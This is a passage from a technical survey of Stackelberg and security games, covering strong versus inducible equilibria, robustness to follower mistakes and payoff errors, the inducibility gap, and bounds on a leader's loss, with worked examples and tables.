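To measure how common this is, Guo and colleagues generated 50 random games for each of ten combinations of 400 to 800 targets, three or five guards, and 18 to 30 schedules that each cover 24 to 42 targets. Depending on the combination, the SSE value was higher than its strategy could guarantee in 18% to 38% of the games, and the strategy was suboptimal in 4% to 14%. In most of the games where the value was too high, therefore, the defender would still have chosen a commitment with the best available guarantee, but would have expected too much from it. An agency that uses the SSE value to decide how many guards to hire may hire too few.

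These percentages depend on how Guo and colleagues drew the payoffs. Rewards were whole numbers from 0 to 5 and penalties whole numbers from −5 to 0, so exact coincidences were common among the hundreds of targets. The failure requires such a coincidence because the largest margin by which the defender can make the target the attacker's best choice must be exactly zero. If the payoffs came from a continuous distribution, a target that the attacker might choose would be inducible with probability one, however restrictive the routes.

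The coincidence need not be visible in the payoffs. In another example by Guo and colleagues, no two targets have the same payoffs, and one guard covers either targets 1, 2 and 3 or target 4. If the guard covers targets 1, 2 and 3 with probability c, they give the attacker expected payoffs of 1 − 2c, 2(1 − 2c) and 3(1 − 2c). Of these three, target 3 is best for the attacker when c is below 1/2 and target 1 is best when c is above it. Target 2 is only as good as the others at c = 1/2, where all three tie. The defender gets 100 for stopping an attack on target 2 and 0 for failing, so the SSE has c = 1/2 and gives her 50 if the attacker chooses target 2. Commitments close to it guarantee her about 0. The ISE strategy covers target 4 with probability 5/14 and guarantees her about 8.8.

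Small differences in payoffs remove the exact tie, but the defender's result then depends on those differences. If the attacker's payoffs at target 2 in the route game were both 0.01 higher, target 2 would be inducible and the defender could get −1/3. To induce an attack there while splitting the rest of the guard's time equally between B and C, the defender would have to use route A with a probability between 0.330 and 0.335. If both payoffs were 0.01 lower, the attacker would never choose target 2 and V(G) would be −1/2. A defender that can't estimate the attacker's payoffs to within 0.01 can't tell which of these cases applies.

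### Pure or unstable

Even when the response is inducible, Bulinski and colleagues' theorem still applies. The optimal commitment is almost always either pure and stable or mixed and unstable, and in the mixed case the follower has a tied response that gives the leader a lower payoff.

The proof starts with the case where the follower's payoffs are fixed and only the leader's are random. The best-response regions depend only on the follower's payoffs, so their corners form a fixed, finite set of candidates for the optimal commitment. The leader's payoff at each candidate is a weighted sum of its random payoffs. Two candidates tie only if those random payoffs satisfy a particular linear equation, which has probability zero, so with probability one a single candidate is best.

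Suppose this best commitment x* is mixed and lies at a corner of the region X(j). If j were the only best response to x*, it would remain the best response after any small enough shift. The leader could then move the same small amount of probability in either direction between two rows that x* uses and stay inside X(j). That would put x* halfway between two other points of the region, so it would not be a corner. The follower must therefore have a second best response k, which almost always gives the leader a lower payoff.

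If the optimal commitment is pure, this argument doesn't apply, and the follower's fixed payoffs may happen to tie in that row. If the follower's payoffs are also random, such a tie has probability zero, so pure commitments are stable.

The two-by-two game shows how much of the theorem concerns mixed commitments. If the follower's payoffs stay fixed and the leader's four payoffs are drawn independently and uniformly from one interval, the even mixture is the leader's optimal commitment with probability 19/48, or about 40%. At that mixture the leader gets the average of whichever column the follower chooses, and the two averages differ unless the columns have the same sum. In the other 60% of cases the leader commits to a single row, and the follower has only one best response.

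The bound on small gaps comes from a similar calculation. Suppose the leader has N rows and its payoffs are uniform between −W and W. Any mixed commitment plays at least one row with probability 1/N or more. With every other payoff held fixed, the leader's payoffs from follower actions j and k differ by at most Δ only if the leader's payoff in that row and column j falls within a window of width at most 2NΔ. That payoff is uniform over an interval of length 2W, so the probability is at most NΔ/W for each corner and each pair of follower actions. Summing over all corners and pairs gives a bound proportional to Δ/W. The two-by-two game has one mixed corner and one pair, so with payoffs between −10 and 10, the probability that the leader should mix and risks losing no more than 0.1 to an unfavourable tie is at most 2%.

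None of this conflicts with von Stengel and Zamir's theorem that the optimistic and pessimistic values are equal in generic games. The theorem is about the payoff the leader can approach with commitments near the optimal one, while instability is a property of the optimal commitment itself.

How close the leader's commitment should be to the point where the follower is indifferent is a separate decision, because a follower that gives up a little of its own payoff can still cause the leader a large loss.

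| Probability of a | Leader expects if the follower plays d | Leader expects if the follower plays c | Follower's loss from playing c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.499 | 2.499 | 0.499 | 0.002 |
| 0.49 | 2.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 0.45 | 2.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

The leader loses 0.049 by moving from 0.499 to 0.45, but the follower then loses fifty times as much from the harmful mistake. Bulinski and colleagues recommend that leaders whose optimal strategy is mixed use robust methods to set the distance from the tie deliberately.

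The theorem assumes that every cell of the leader's payoff matrix can vary independently. Security games don't meet this assumption, because many allocations give the same payoff for an attack on a given target. The conclusion usually still holds in these games because an optimal defender shifts coverage until the attacker is indifferent between two or more targets.

Bulinski and colleagues also apply the theorem to satisfaction games, in which the follower only cares whether its payoff reaches a threshold. Earlier researchers had conjectured that the leader never does worse against such a follower than against one that maximises its payoff. A two-by-two game gives a counterexample. With the leader's payoff listed first, its first row is (0, 1), (3, 0) and its second row is (1, 1), (2, 2). The SSE value is 2.5, which the leader gets by mixing the rows evenly. If the follower is satisfied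 with any payoff of at least 1, its payoffs of 1 and 2 both become 1, and the first column always satisfies it. It is then willing to choose the second column only if the leader commits to the second row, which gives the leader 2. This still requires the follower to break a tie in the leader's favour, and the pessimistic value is 1. The conjecture does hold when the original game has a pure optimal commitment, so for almost all leader payoffs it holds whenever the SSE is stable.

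### Risk-averse players and several followers

So far, we could treat the follower's response as a single action, because the leader's payoff from a mixture of best responses is the average of its payoffs from each one. This changes when players care about risk. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) studies games in which the payoffs also depend on an environment that neither player controls, such as the weather. Each player averages over the randomisation in both strategies, then applies its own risk measure to the remaining uncertainty about the environment.

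One such measure is the mean-semideviation, which subtracts from the expected payoff a multiple of the average amount by which the payoff falls short of it. For two equally likely outcomes and a multiple of 1, the measure equals a quarter of the better outcome plus three quarters of the worse one. In Sinha's example the follower chooses between a safe action and a risky one. If the follower plays the risky action, the leader gets 1 in the first state of the environment and 0 in the second. If it plays the safe action, these payoffs are reversed. Either action alone is worth 1/4 under the measure. An even mixture gives the leader 1/2 in both states, so it is worth 1/2.

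The follower prefers the safe action when the leader's probability for its first row is below 1/2, and the risky action when it is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, the safe action gives the follower 3/8 in both states, and the risky one gives 3/4 or 1/4, which is also worth 3/8, as is every mixture of the two actions. The optimistic value is 1/2, reached when the follower mixes evenly, but nearby commitments produce only one of the two pure actions, and the pessimistic value is 1/4. Small changes in the payoffs fixed this problem in the route game, but they don't fix it here. They move the point of indifference, but the follower is still indifferent among a range of mixtures there, and the leader still wants the follower to choose one from the middle of that range.

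Sinha gives two conditions that together restore inducibility. The first is that the follower's risk measure must reward hedging strictly. If two random payoffs differ by more than a constant, the value of a mixture of them must be higher than the corresponding average of their separate values. The mean-semideviation fails this condition, and so does conditional value at risk, which averages the worst outcomes. Both measures double when all payoffs double, and Sinha shows that no measure with this scaling property can satisfy the condition. Entropic utility satisfies it. For a random payoff X and a parameter θ > 0, it equals

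−(1/θ) log E[exp(−θX)],

so larger values of θ give more weight to bad outcomes.

The second condition, active-tie independence, rules out ties that no attitude to risk can break. If the follower's payoffs do not depend on the state of the environment, it has no risk to hedge. Sinha shows that inducibility can then fail even with entropic utility, because the follower is indifferent between two actions and the leader wants a mixture of them. Roughly, the condition requires that no two different mixtures of the follower's tied actions give the same payoff in every state.

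When both conditions hold, the follower has exactly one best response to each commitment, possibly a mixed one. Two responses with different payoffs in some state can't both be optimal, because their average would be strictly better, and the second condition rules out two best responses with identical payoffs. The response also changes continuously with the commitment, whereas a risk-neutral follower jumps from one action to another at a tie. The optimistic and pessimistic values are therefore equal, and the leader can safely play the optimal commitment itself. However, Sinha proves that finding even an approximately optimal commitment against such a follower is NP-hard.

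The favourable rule is also harder to defend when there are several followers. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, accept it for a single follower, who loses nothing by breaking ties in the leader's favour. Several followers, however, play a game among themselves after seeing the commitment, and that game may have more than one Nash equilibrium. The followers aren't indifferent between these equilibria, and they may all prefer another to the leader's favourite. Li and colleagues therefore let the leader plan for the worst equilibrium. They include approximate equilibria, in which no follower can gain more than ε by deviating, and then let ε go to zero. The resulting value can be lower than the leader would get in the worst exact equilibrium, because some outcomes that are bad for the leader are approximate equilibria for every positive ε but are not exact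 equilibria.

### Choosing among several equilibria

All SSEs of a game give the leader the same value, but their commitments can perform very differently when the attacker does something unexpected. *Refinement of Strong Stackelberg Equilibria in Security Games* (An, Tambe and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with three targets and two guards who can go anywhere.

| Target | Defender, uncovered | Defender, covered | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered |
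|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 |

Target 3 is so valuable that the attacker chooses it even when a guard is always there. The defender earns 6 as long as target 3 has full coverage and target 1 has at least 1/3, and can allocate the rest of the second guard's time freely. One SSE commitment keeps the second guard at target 1. Another has the guard spend 0.75 of the time at target 1 and 0.25 at target 2.

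Now suppose the attacker can't reach target 3, perhaps because it failed to get a ticket or a visa. Against the first commitment it attacks target 2, and the defender gets 2. Against the second it is indifferent between targets 1 and 2. The defender gets 3.75 if the attacker chooses target 1 and 2.25 if it chooses target 2, so the higher payoff again relies on a favourable tie-break. In this case, though, the defender can remove the tie by shifting coverage slightly. With coverage of 0.74 at target 1 and 0.26 at target 2, the attacker strictly prefers target 1 and the defender gets 3.74.

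An and colleagues rank SSEs by the defender's payoff when the attacker hits its first-choice target, then by the payoff when that target is unavailable and the attacker hits its second choice, and so on. Their algorithm solves the game, fixes the coverage of the attacked target, removes that target from the attacker's options and solves the rest again, without making any other target more attractive than the first. It stops when no resources or targets remain. This refinement does not lower the defender's payoff against an unconstrained attacker.

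If guards can go anywhere, the SSE is unique exactly when the defender runs out of resources before it would have to give a tied target more than full coverage. Restricting where guards can go creates many more games with multiple SSEs. In a game with two airports and one marshal at each, the attacker may always prefer a flight from the second airport, so any assignment of the marshal at the first airport is part of an SSE, and a standard solver returns an arbitrary one.

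In 100 random games with five resources, the refined and standard strategies gave the defender the same payoff when the attacker hit its best target, but the refined strategies gave the defender much more when the attacker had to attack its second to fifth choice. They also did better when An and colleagues added random noise to the attacker's payoffs, though they had not designed the method for such errors. *Equilibrium Refinement in Security Games with Arbitrary Scheduling Constraints* (2018) shows that existing refinements can fail when guards must follow schedules, and replaces them with an iterative algorithm that solves a series of zero-sum games.

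### The price of a safety margin

Defenders of the SSE can reply that a leader seldom has to give up much to avoid relying on ties. The simplest precaution is to require the desired response to beat every other one by a margin ε. In the linear program for response j, each constraint becomes

u_F(x, j) ≥ u_F(x, k) + ε,

and the program stays linear. In the two-by-two game, a margin of 0.02 gives p = 0.49 and a payoff of 2.49. In the route game, the same margin makes the program for target 2 infeasible, and the best remaining one returns about −0.502. Comparing this with V(G) = −1/3 shows the defender at once that the SSE value is out of reach. If V(G) were attainable, the result would approach it as ε shrank.

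*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) measured how much the leader loses by using such margins in games where followers may disguise their type. Payoffs ranged from −1 to 1, and the results are averages over 100 games in each setting.

| Margin | Leader's payoff as a share of the optimistic value |
|---|---|
| 0.001 or less | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.97–0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.61–0.79 |

The desired responses were almost always inducible. The only games with no solution were 9 out of 100 in one of the five settings, at a margin of 0.1. A margin of 0.01 guards against exact ties and very small errors, and lowers the leader's value by 2% or 3%. A margin of 0.1, which might be needed against a careless or badly estimated follower, lowers it by a fifth or more. The game's inducibility gap is the largest margin that the leader can create for every follower action at once.

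Securing a margin can leave the leader worse off than an unfavourable tie-break would. In a game from *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, one row gives the leader 1 if the follower plays its first action and 0.95 if it plays its second, while the follower gets 1 either way. To make the first action better for the follower by 0.1, the leader would have to play another row, which gives the leader 0, with probability 0.1. This would lower the leader's payoff to 0.9. If the leader always plays the good row instead, the follower is indifferent and the leader gets at least 0.95.

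Existing algorithms are enough to plan for unfavourable ties. Guo and colleagues show that a defender can find an ISE by testing each target with one linear program, deleting the targets that are not inducible, and computing an ordinary SSE of the smaller game. The deletion is safe because a non-inducible target with no identical twin is never the attacker's only best response, so some inducible target is always at least as good for the attacker. On random games with 50 to 400 targets, finding the ISE took almost the same time as finding the SSE.

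## Defining and bounding the loss when the game is perturbed

A safety margin always lowers the leader's payoff, but it helps only if the game the leader plays, G′, differs from the game it solved, G. To judge whether a margin is worthwhile, the leader needs to know how much it could lose from such a difference, called a perturbation. G′ includes the follower's actual behaviour as well as the true payoffs, so a follower's mistakes are also a perturbation.

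### Three measures of loss

Let V(G′) be the highest payoff available to a leader who knows G′, and let W be what the commitment computed for G earns in G′. There are three useful differences between these numbers and V(G):

- The change in value is V(G) − V(G′).
- The loss from the old commitment is V(G′) − W.
- The shortfall is V(G) − W.

The shortfall is the sum of the change in value and the loss from the old commitment, since V(G′) cancels when the two are added. Even a leader who knew G′ would bear the change in value, while the loss from the old commitment results from not knowing G′. This loss is never negative, because no commitment earns more than V(G′) in G′. The change in value and the shortfall are negative if the perturbation helps the leader enough.

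Suppose the leader solves the two-by-two game and commits to the even mixture, but the follower's payoff at (a, c) is really 1.1 instead of 1. If the leader plays a with probability p, the follower expects 1.1p from c and 1 − p from d, so it is indifferent at p = 1/2.1, or about 0.476, and prefers c above that. A leader who knew this would commit to p = 1/2.1 and earn about 2.476. The leader who commits to p = 0.5 gives the follower 0.55 from c and 0.5 from d, so the follower plays c and the leader earns 0.5.

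| Follower's payoff at (a, c) | V(G′) | Old commitment earns | Change in value | Loss from old commitment | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.526 | 2.5 | −0.026 | 0.026 | 0 |
| 1.001 | 2.4998 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 1.9998 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 2.476 | 0.5 | 0.024 | 1.976 | 2 |

The value hardly changes, but the leader loses most of its payoff even if the error is only 0.001. An error in the other direction barely reduces the payoff. A leader who commits to playing a with probability 0.45 earns 2.45 in all three games and in the original one, which is 0.05 below V(G).

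Researchers use various names for these quantities and seldom report all three. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han, Wu and Xu) uses "price of robustness" for the change in value when the follower may make small mistakes. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) bounds both the change in value, which it calls the SSE utility difference, and the loss from a modified commitment. Bulinski and colleagues use "gap" for the shortfall when the follower breaks a tie against the leader. In the two-by-two game the gap is 2, the same as the shortfall from an error of 0.001, because an arbitrarily small error can break the tie against the leader. Reporting only the change in value would make this game look very robust.

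### What can differ between the two games

Errors in the leader's payoffs do the least damage. If each payoff is wrong by at most ε, the follower's best responses stay the same, and the leader's expected payoff from any commitment and response is within ε of the estimate. If the follower also breaks ties as before, the value changes by at most ε, the shortfall is at most ε, and the loss from keeping the old commitment is at most 2ε.

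That loss can exceed ε when the errors also make another commitment more attractive. Suppose the leader thinks it gets 2.4 from (a, c), so the even mixture, at 2.5, still looks best. If it actually gets 2.6 from (a, c), 2.8 from (a, d) and 1.8 from (b, d), the even mixture earns 2.3 and committing to a earns 2.6. The leader loses 0.3 by playing the even mixture, although no payoff is off by more than 0.2.

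Errors in execution change the probabilities that the leader plays, and errors in observation change the probabilities that the follower believes it plays, while the payoffs stay the same. Suppose the follower watches the leader 101 times and treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. If the leader plays the even mixture, the follower has a one-half chance of seeing a more often than b and responding with c, so the leader earns 1.5 on average instead of 2.5. The average is the same after 1,001 observations, because a is still equally likely to appear more or less often than b. If the leader plays a with probability 0.45, it earns about 2.14 on average when the follower has watched 101 times and about 2.45 when it has watched 1,001 times.

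Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, reach the same conclusion for games in general. They move the SSE commitment slightly inward from the edge of its best-response region, so that the follower responds as intended with high probability and the leader still earns close to V(G). This trade-off doesn't arise if the SSE commitment is pure, because the follower sees the same action every time.

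A follower that knows its payoffs and the commitment may also choose a slightly suboptimal action. Finally, the players may have more or fewer actions than the leader assumed. A new action for the leader can't lower V, and the old commitment earns what it did before, so the leader only misses a possible gain. A new action for the follower can be much more harmful.

| Perturbation of the two-by-two game | V(G′) | Old commitment earns | Change in value | Loss from old commitment | Shortfall |
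|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader gets 2.9 instead of 3 from (a, d) | 2.45 | 2.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Leader's probability of a may be off by up to 0.02 | 2.46 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 1.96 | 2 |
| Follower may choose any action less than 0.1 worse than the best | 2.45 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 2 |
| Follower has a new action, worth 0.6 to it and 0 to the leader | 2.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Follower can no longer play d | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

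The second and third rows assume the worst case for the leader. In the last row, the change in value is the larger part of the shortfall, because no commitment can achieve much without d.

Removing a follower action that is never a best response doesn't affect V(G), but Wu and colleagues give an example where leaving such an action out of the model is dangerous for the leader.

| | Follower's first action | Follower's second action |
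|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| **Row 2** | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

The follower always gets 0.1 more from its second action, so the leader's SSE commitment is row 2 and V(G) is 1.1. If the follower mistakenly plays its first action against this commitment, it lowers its own payoff by only 0.1, but the leader gets −99. If the leader instead plays row 1 with probability 0.503, it expects about 1 or more whichever action the follower takes, which is at most about 0.1 less than V(G).

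### Treating payoff errors as mistakes

For many purposes, a leader can use one theory to plan for wrong payoffs, poor observation and careless followers, because an error in the follower's payoffs has the same effect on the leader as a small mistake by the follower.

Suppose no follower payoff in G′ differs from its value in G by more than ε. Expected payoffs are averages, so they also differ by at most ε. Write u′_F for the follower's payoffs in G′, and let k be its best response to x in that game. For any other action j,

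u_F(x, k) ≥ u′_F(x, k) − ε ≥ u′_F(x, j) − ε ≥ u_F(x, j) − 2ε.

The follower's reply is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one in the original game. The factor 2 is necessary. If c is worth 0.1 more to the follower than the leader thinks and d is worth 0.1 less, the follower switches to c at p = 0.4, where the original payoffs are 0.4 from c and 0.6 from d, a gap of 2ε. Conversely, for a given commitment, errors of at most ε can turn any action less than 2ε worse than the best into the follower's best response.

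Observation errors work the same way. Suppose the follower's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and it misplaces a total probability of τ in its beliefs about the commitment. It misjudges each expected payoff by at most τ, so its reply is at most 2τ worse than its best reply. A new follower action can't be treated this way because it doesn't correspond to any mistake in the original game.

### Robust Stackelberg equilibrium

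Gan and his co-authors, whose work appeared in *Mathematical Programming* in 2025, let the leader plan for every reply that costs the follower less than δ. The set of near-optimal replies to x is

BR_δ(x) = {j : u_F(x, j) > max_k u_F(x, k) − δ}.

A δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium (δ-RSE) consists of a commitment x that maximises the minimum of u_L(x, j) over the actions j in BR_δ(x), and the action that attains that minimum. The leader's payoff in this equilibrium is the robust value, R(δ). The definition does not depend on why the follower errs.

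The strict inequality in the definition guarantees that a δ-RSE exists. In the two-by-two game with δ = 0.2, the follower gets 0.4 from c and 0.6 from d at p = 0.4, so c is exactly 0.2 worse. The strict inequality excludes c, and the leader earns 2.4. If the definition used ≥, c would count as a possible reply and the leader would get 0.4. No commitment would then be optimal, for the same reason that a WSE may not exist.

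A δ-RSE exists in general because an action that satisfies the strict inequality at a commitment x also satisfies it at every commitment close enough to x. Any harmful reply at x is therefore already possible at nearby commitments, so the leader's worst-case payoff can't suddenly drop when a sequence of improving commitments reaches its limit. Gan and colleagues instead give an algorithm that finds a δ-RSE in any game. They point out that an earlier program, published by Pita and co-authors in 2010, used non-strict inequalities throughout. In that model, the follower effectively breaks ties against the leader among replies less than δ below the best, but in the leader's favour when a reply is exactly δ below the best.

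### The inducibility gap and the main bound

How much the leader must give up depends on how easily it can make one follower action clearly better than the others. The inducibility gap Δ of a game is the largest number such that, for each follower action j, the leader has some commitment x^j that makes j better than every other action by at least Δ:

Δ = min_j max_x min_{k≠j} [u_F(x, j) − u_F(x, k)].

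The leader may use a different commitment for each j. One formula in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* reverses the outer minimum and maximum. Under that order, a single commitment would have to make every action better than all the others, so the gap could never be positive. In the two-by-two game, committing to a makes c better by 1 and committing to b makes d better by 1, so Δ = 1.

Gan and colleagues scale both players' payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and prove that, whenever 0 < δ < Δ,

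R(δ) ≥ V(G) − δ/Δ.

The proof quantifies the usual defence of favourable tie-breaking. Let (x*, j*) be an SSE. The leader plays x* with probability 1 − δ/Δ and x^{j*} with probability δ/Δ. Because j* is a best response to x*, its margin in the mixture is at least (δ/Δ) × Δ = δ, so j* is the only near-optimal reply. The leader's payoff from x^{j*} is nonnegative and V(G) is at most 1, so the leader earns at least (1 − δ/Δ)V(G) ≥ V(G) − δ/Δ.

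The proof also gives the leader a commitment that it can compute quickly and whose shortfall is at most δ/Δ. Because the proof uses only the margin for j*, the leader can replace Δ with the largest margin it can create for j*, the response it wants. This matters when some irrelevant follower action is hard to induce.

In the two-by-two game, the leader's payoffs run from 0 to 3, so the bound in the original units is 2.5 − 3δ. The true robust value is 2.5 − δ/2 for δ up to 1.

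| δ | Robust probability of a | R(δ) | Lower bound | Even mixture guarantees | Maximin strategy guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.49 | 2.44 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 2.45 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | none | 0.5 | 1 |
| above 1 | 1 | 1 | none | 0.5 | 1 |

A leader who wants protection against any errors of up to 0.1 in the follower's payoffs needs the row for δ = 0.2, which would show p = 0.4 and a payoff of 2.4. Choosing p = 0.45 is enough if only the payoff at (a, c) is uncertain and that payoff is below about 1.22.

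The bound is pessimistic here, but no better one holds for all games. Suppose one row gives the leader 1 if the follower plays its first action and 0 if it plays its second, while the follower gets 1/2 either way. Two other rows always give the leader 0. One of them gives the follower 1 for its first action and 0 for its second, and the other does the reverse. The gap and V(G) are both 1. To make the first action better for the follower by δ, the leader must put probability δ on the row that favors that action, so the leader earns 1 − δ, which equals the bound.

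In games where the SSE commitment is pure and the follower strictly prefers its response by some margin, the leader can keep V(G) for every δ up to that margin. Gan and colleagues construct one such game.

| | Follower's first action | Follower's second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0, 1 | 0.8, 0.4 |
| **Row 2** | 0.5, 0 | 0.8, 0.4 |
| **Row 3** | 1, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Committing to row 3 earns 1 as long as δ is at most 0.1. For larger δ, the leader has to play row 1 some of the time to keep the follower on its first action, and R(δ) falls as 1.2 − 2δ. It stops falling at δ = 0.2, because row 3 earns at least 0.8 whatever the follower does. Bulinski and colleagues' theorem implies that, for almost all payoffs, the leader loses nothing when δ is small enough if and only if the optimal commitment is pure.

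### Small gaps, large jumps

If Δ is zero, the robust value may stay below V(G) however small δ is. This happens, for example, in a game with one leader action and two follower actions, where the follower gets 1 from either action and the leader gets 0 if the follower plays one and 1 if the follower plays the other. V(G) is 1, but R(δ) is 0 for every positive δ. A zero gap doesn't cause this loss if it comes from an action other than the SSE response.

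If δ is larger than Δ, the robust value can fall abruptly. This happens in the version of the two-by-two game with a third follower action, e, that always gives the follower 0.51 and the leader 4. At p = 0.5, e gives the follower 0.01 more than c or d, and no commitment makes the margin larger. For δ up to 0.01, the leader can count on the follower playing e and earn 4. Once δ exceeds 0.01, no commitment makes e the only near-optimal reply, and R(δ) drops to 2.5.

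A game can have several such jumps. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* gives an example in which each player has five actions and both get 0 unless they choose actions with the same number. For matching on actions 1 to 5, the leader gets 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the follower gets ε, 2ε, 3ε, 4ε and 1, where ε is small. The better an outcome is for the leader, the less the follower would lose by choosing a different action. R(δ) falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 as δ passes ε, 2ε, 3ε and 4ε.

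Between these extremes, for δ < δ′ < Δ, the robust value falls by at most (δ′ − δ)/(Δ − δ) as δ rises to δ′, so a leader who slightly misjudges how careless the follower is loses little unless δ is close to Δ. By contrast, in contracts between an employer and a worker whose effort it can't observe, the employer's robust value is continuous for all δ between 0 and 1, whatever the inducibility gap, according to *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025). Robustness still always costs the employer something. Because the worker can opt out, a robust contract that earns the employer anything must leave the worker at least δ, so the employer gets at most the total surplus minus δ.

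With many followers, an arbitrarily small error can change the leader's value greatly. *Optimization frameworks and sensitivity analysis of Stackelberg mean-field games* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2022) studies a leader who plans for the worst approximate equilibrium among infinitely many identical followers, none of whom could gain more than ε by deviating. In its example, the leader is a predator, and each of its prey chooses between a shelter worth 1 and an exposed place worth the share of prey there minus 0.1. A predator who hunts at the exposed place gets 1 minus that share, because a crowd can fight back.

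If ε is exactly 0.1, the prey may all gather in the exposed place, since each gets 0.9 there and could gain only 0.1 by leaving. The predator then gets 0. Suppose the predator's model sets the prey's payoff in the exposed place slightly too low. In the model, full exposure is no longer an approximate equilibrium, at most about a tenth of the prey go there, and hunting is worth about 0.9.

Guo, Hu and Zhang also let the predator hunt lazily, for a third of the usual reward plus 0.3. In the model, full effort is worth about 0.9 and lazy hunting about 0.6, so the predator hunts with full effort. In the actual game it then gets 0, when lazy hunting would have guaranteed 0.3. The change in value is about 0.6, the loss from the old commitment is 0.3 and the shortfall is about 0.9. None of them shrinks as the model's error goes to zero. The jump occurs only when ε is exactly at the threshold, but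 a predator who doesn't know the threshold can't rule this out. Their remedy is to solve the model with a larger ε than the leader expects, just as a leader facing one follower can choose a larger δ.

### Why the two familiar strategies don't suffice

Against near-optimal replies, the SSE commitment and the maximin strategy can both earn at least 1/4 less than a robust commitment. The following game gives this result, with the leader's payoff listed first.

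| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 1/4, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/2 |

The SSE commitment is row 1, with V(G) = 1, but it earns 1/4 if the follower plays action 2. The maximin strategy, row 3, always earns 1/4. For δ up to 1/2, the leader can guarantee 1/2 by playing row 2. The SSE commitment can therefore earn 1/4 less than the robust value of 1/2 and 3/4 less than V(G).

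The inducibility gap is zero in this game because the follower can't tell actions 1 and 2 apart, but the result doesn't depend on that. In the two-by-two game, the gap is 1, the largest possible, and with δ = 0.1 the even mixture still guarantees 1.95 less than the robust commitment, while the maximin strategy guarantees 1.45 less. After scaling the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, these losses are 0.65 and 0.48.

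### Computing a robust commitment

A δ-RSE is harder to find than an SSE, which can be found with one linear program per follower action. The leader also has to decide which follower actions to leave within δ of the best, and n actions have 2ⁿ subsets. The exact algorithm solves linear programs for every subset, so it is practical only when the follower has few actions.

Gan and colleagues prove that for n follower actions it is NP-hard to come within 1/(2n) of the robust value. They start from the covering problem that also makes patrol schedules of three targets hard, in which one has to cover 3k elements with k disjoint triples from a list. Each leader action is a triple, and the follower has three kinds of action:

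- A safe action gives the leader 1/k.
- An action for each element gives the leader 0. It is near-optimal unless the leader covers that element with a total probability of almost 1/k.
- An action for each triple gives the leader the probability with which it plays that triple. It is near-optimal as soon as that probability exceeds a tiny threshold.

To earn 1/k, the leader must play each triple either almost never or with probability about 1/k. At most k triples can have the higher probability, and together they must cover every element. If no such cover exists, the leader gets little more than half as much.

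An approximation to any desired accuracy η can be computed in quasi-polynomial time, proportional to about m^{log(2n)/(2η²)} for m leader actions and n follower actions. By a known lemma, every commitment can be replaced by one whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/k, with k of about log(2n)/(2η²), while changing the leader's payoff by at most η against every follower action. The algorithm can therefore search a finite grid of commitments.

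The follower may still respond differently to a commitment and to the neighbouring grid point. The algorithm therefore uses linear programs to search near each grid point for a commitment that makes every harmful action at least δ worse for the follower than the best one. Gan and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for a fixed accuracy. When δ is well below Δ, the leader can avoid the problem by using the mixture from the proof of the main bound.

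### Bounds for wrong payoffs

The results on near-optimal replies also bound the shortfall from payoff errors. If the leader's model of the follower's payoffs is off by at most ε, the follower's replies are at most 2ε worse than the best reply in that model, so a leader who prepares for such replies has a shortfall of at most about 2ε/Δ.

Wu and colleagues prove a similar result directly and add bounds on the other two measures. The follower's responses depend only on the differences between its payoffs within a row. Adding 5 to all of the follower's payoffs in row a, for example, changes none of its responses, so they ignore errors of this kind. They require the remaining errors to add up to at most ε over the whole matrix, but the proof uses only the weaker condition that no single error exceeds ε.

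Let σ be the inducibility gap of the game that the leader solved. Mixing enough of x^{j*} into the SSE commitment to give j* a margin of 3ε keeps it the best response in G′, because payoff errors can reduce a margin by at most 2ε. The remaining ε makes the preference strict. Since this commitment is available to the leader in G′, V(G′) is at least V(G) − 3ε/σ. The gap itself shrinks by at most 2ε. By applying the same argument to G′, Wu and colleagues bound the loss from the hedged commitment by

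6ε/(σ − 2ε), provided that σ > 5ε.

This bound applies to a hedged commitment, and the unmodified SSE commitment has no such guarantee, as the error of 0.001 showed. In the two-by-two game with ε = 0.1, the hedge lowers the probability of a to 0.3125. The formula allows a loss of 0.75 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 2.25 in the original units, but the actual loss is never more than about 0.29. The formula is most useful for showing that the loss shrinks in proportion to ε, which also makes it possible to learn a good commitment from samples.

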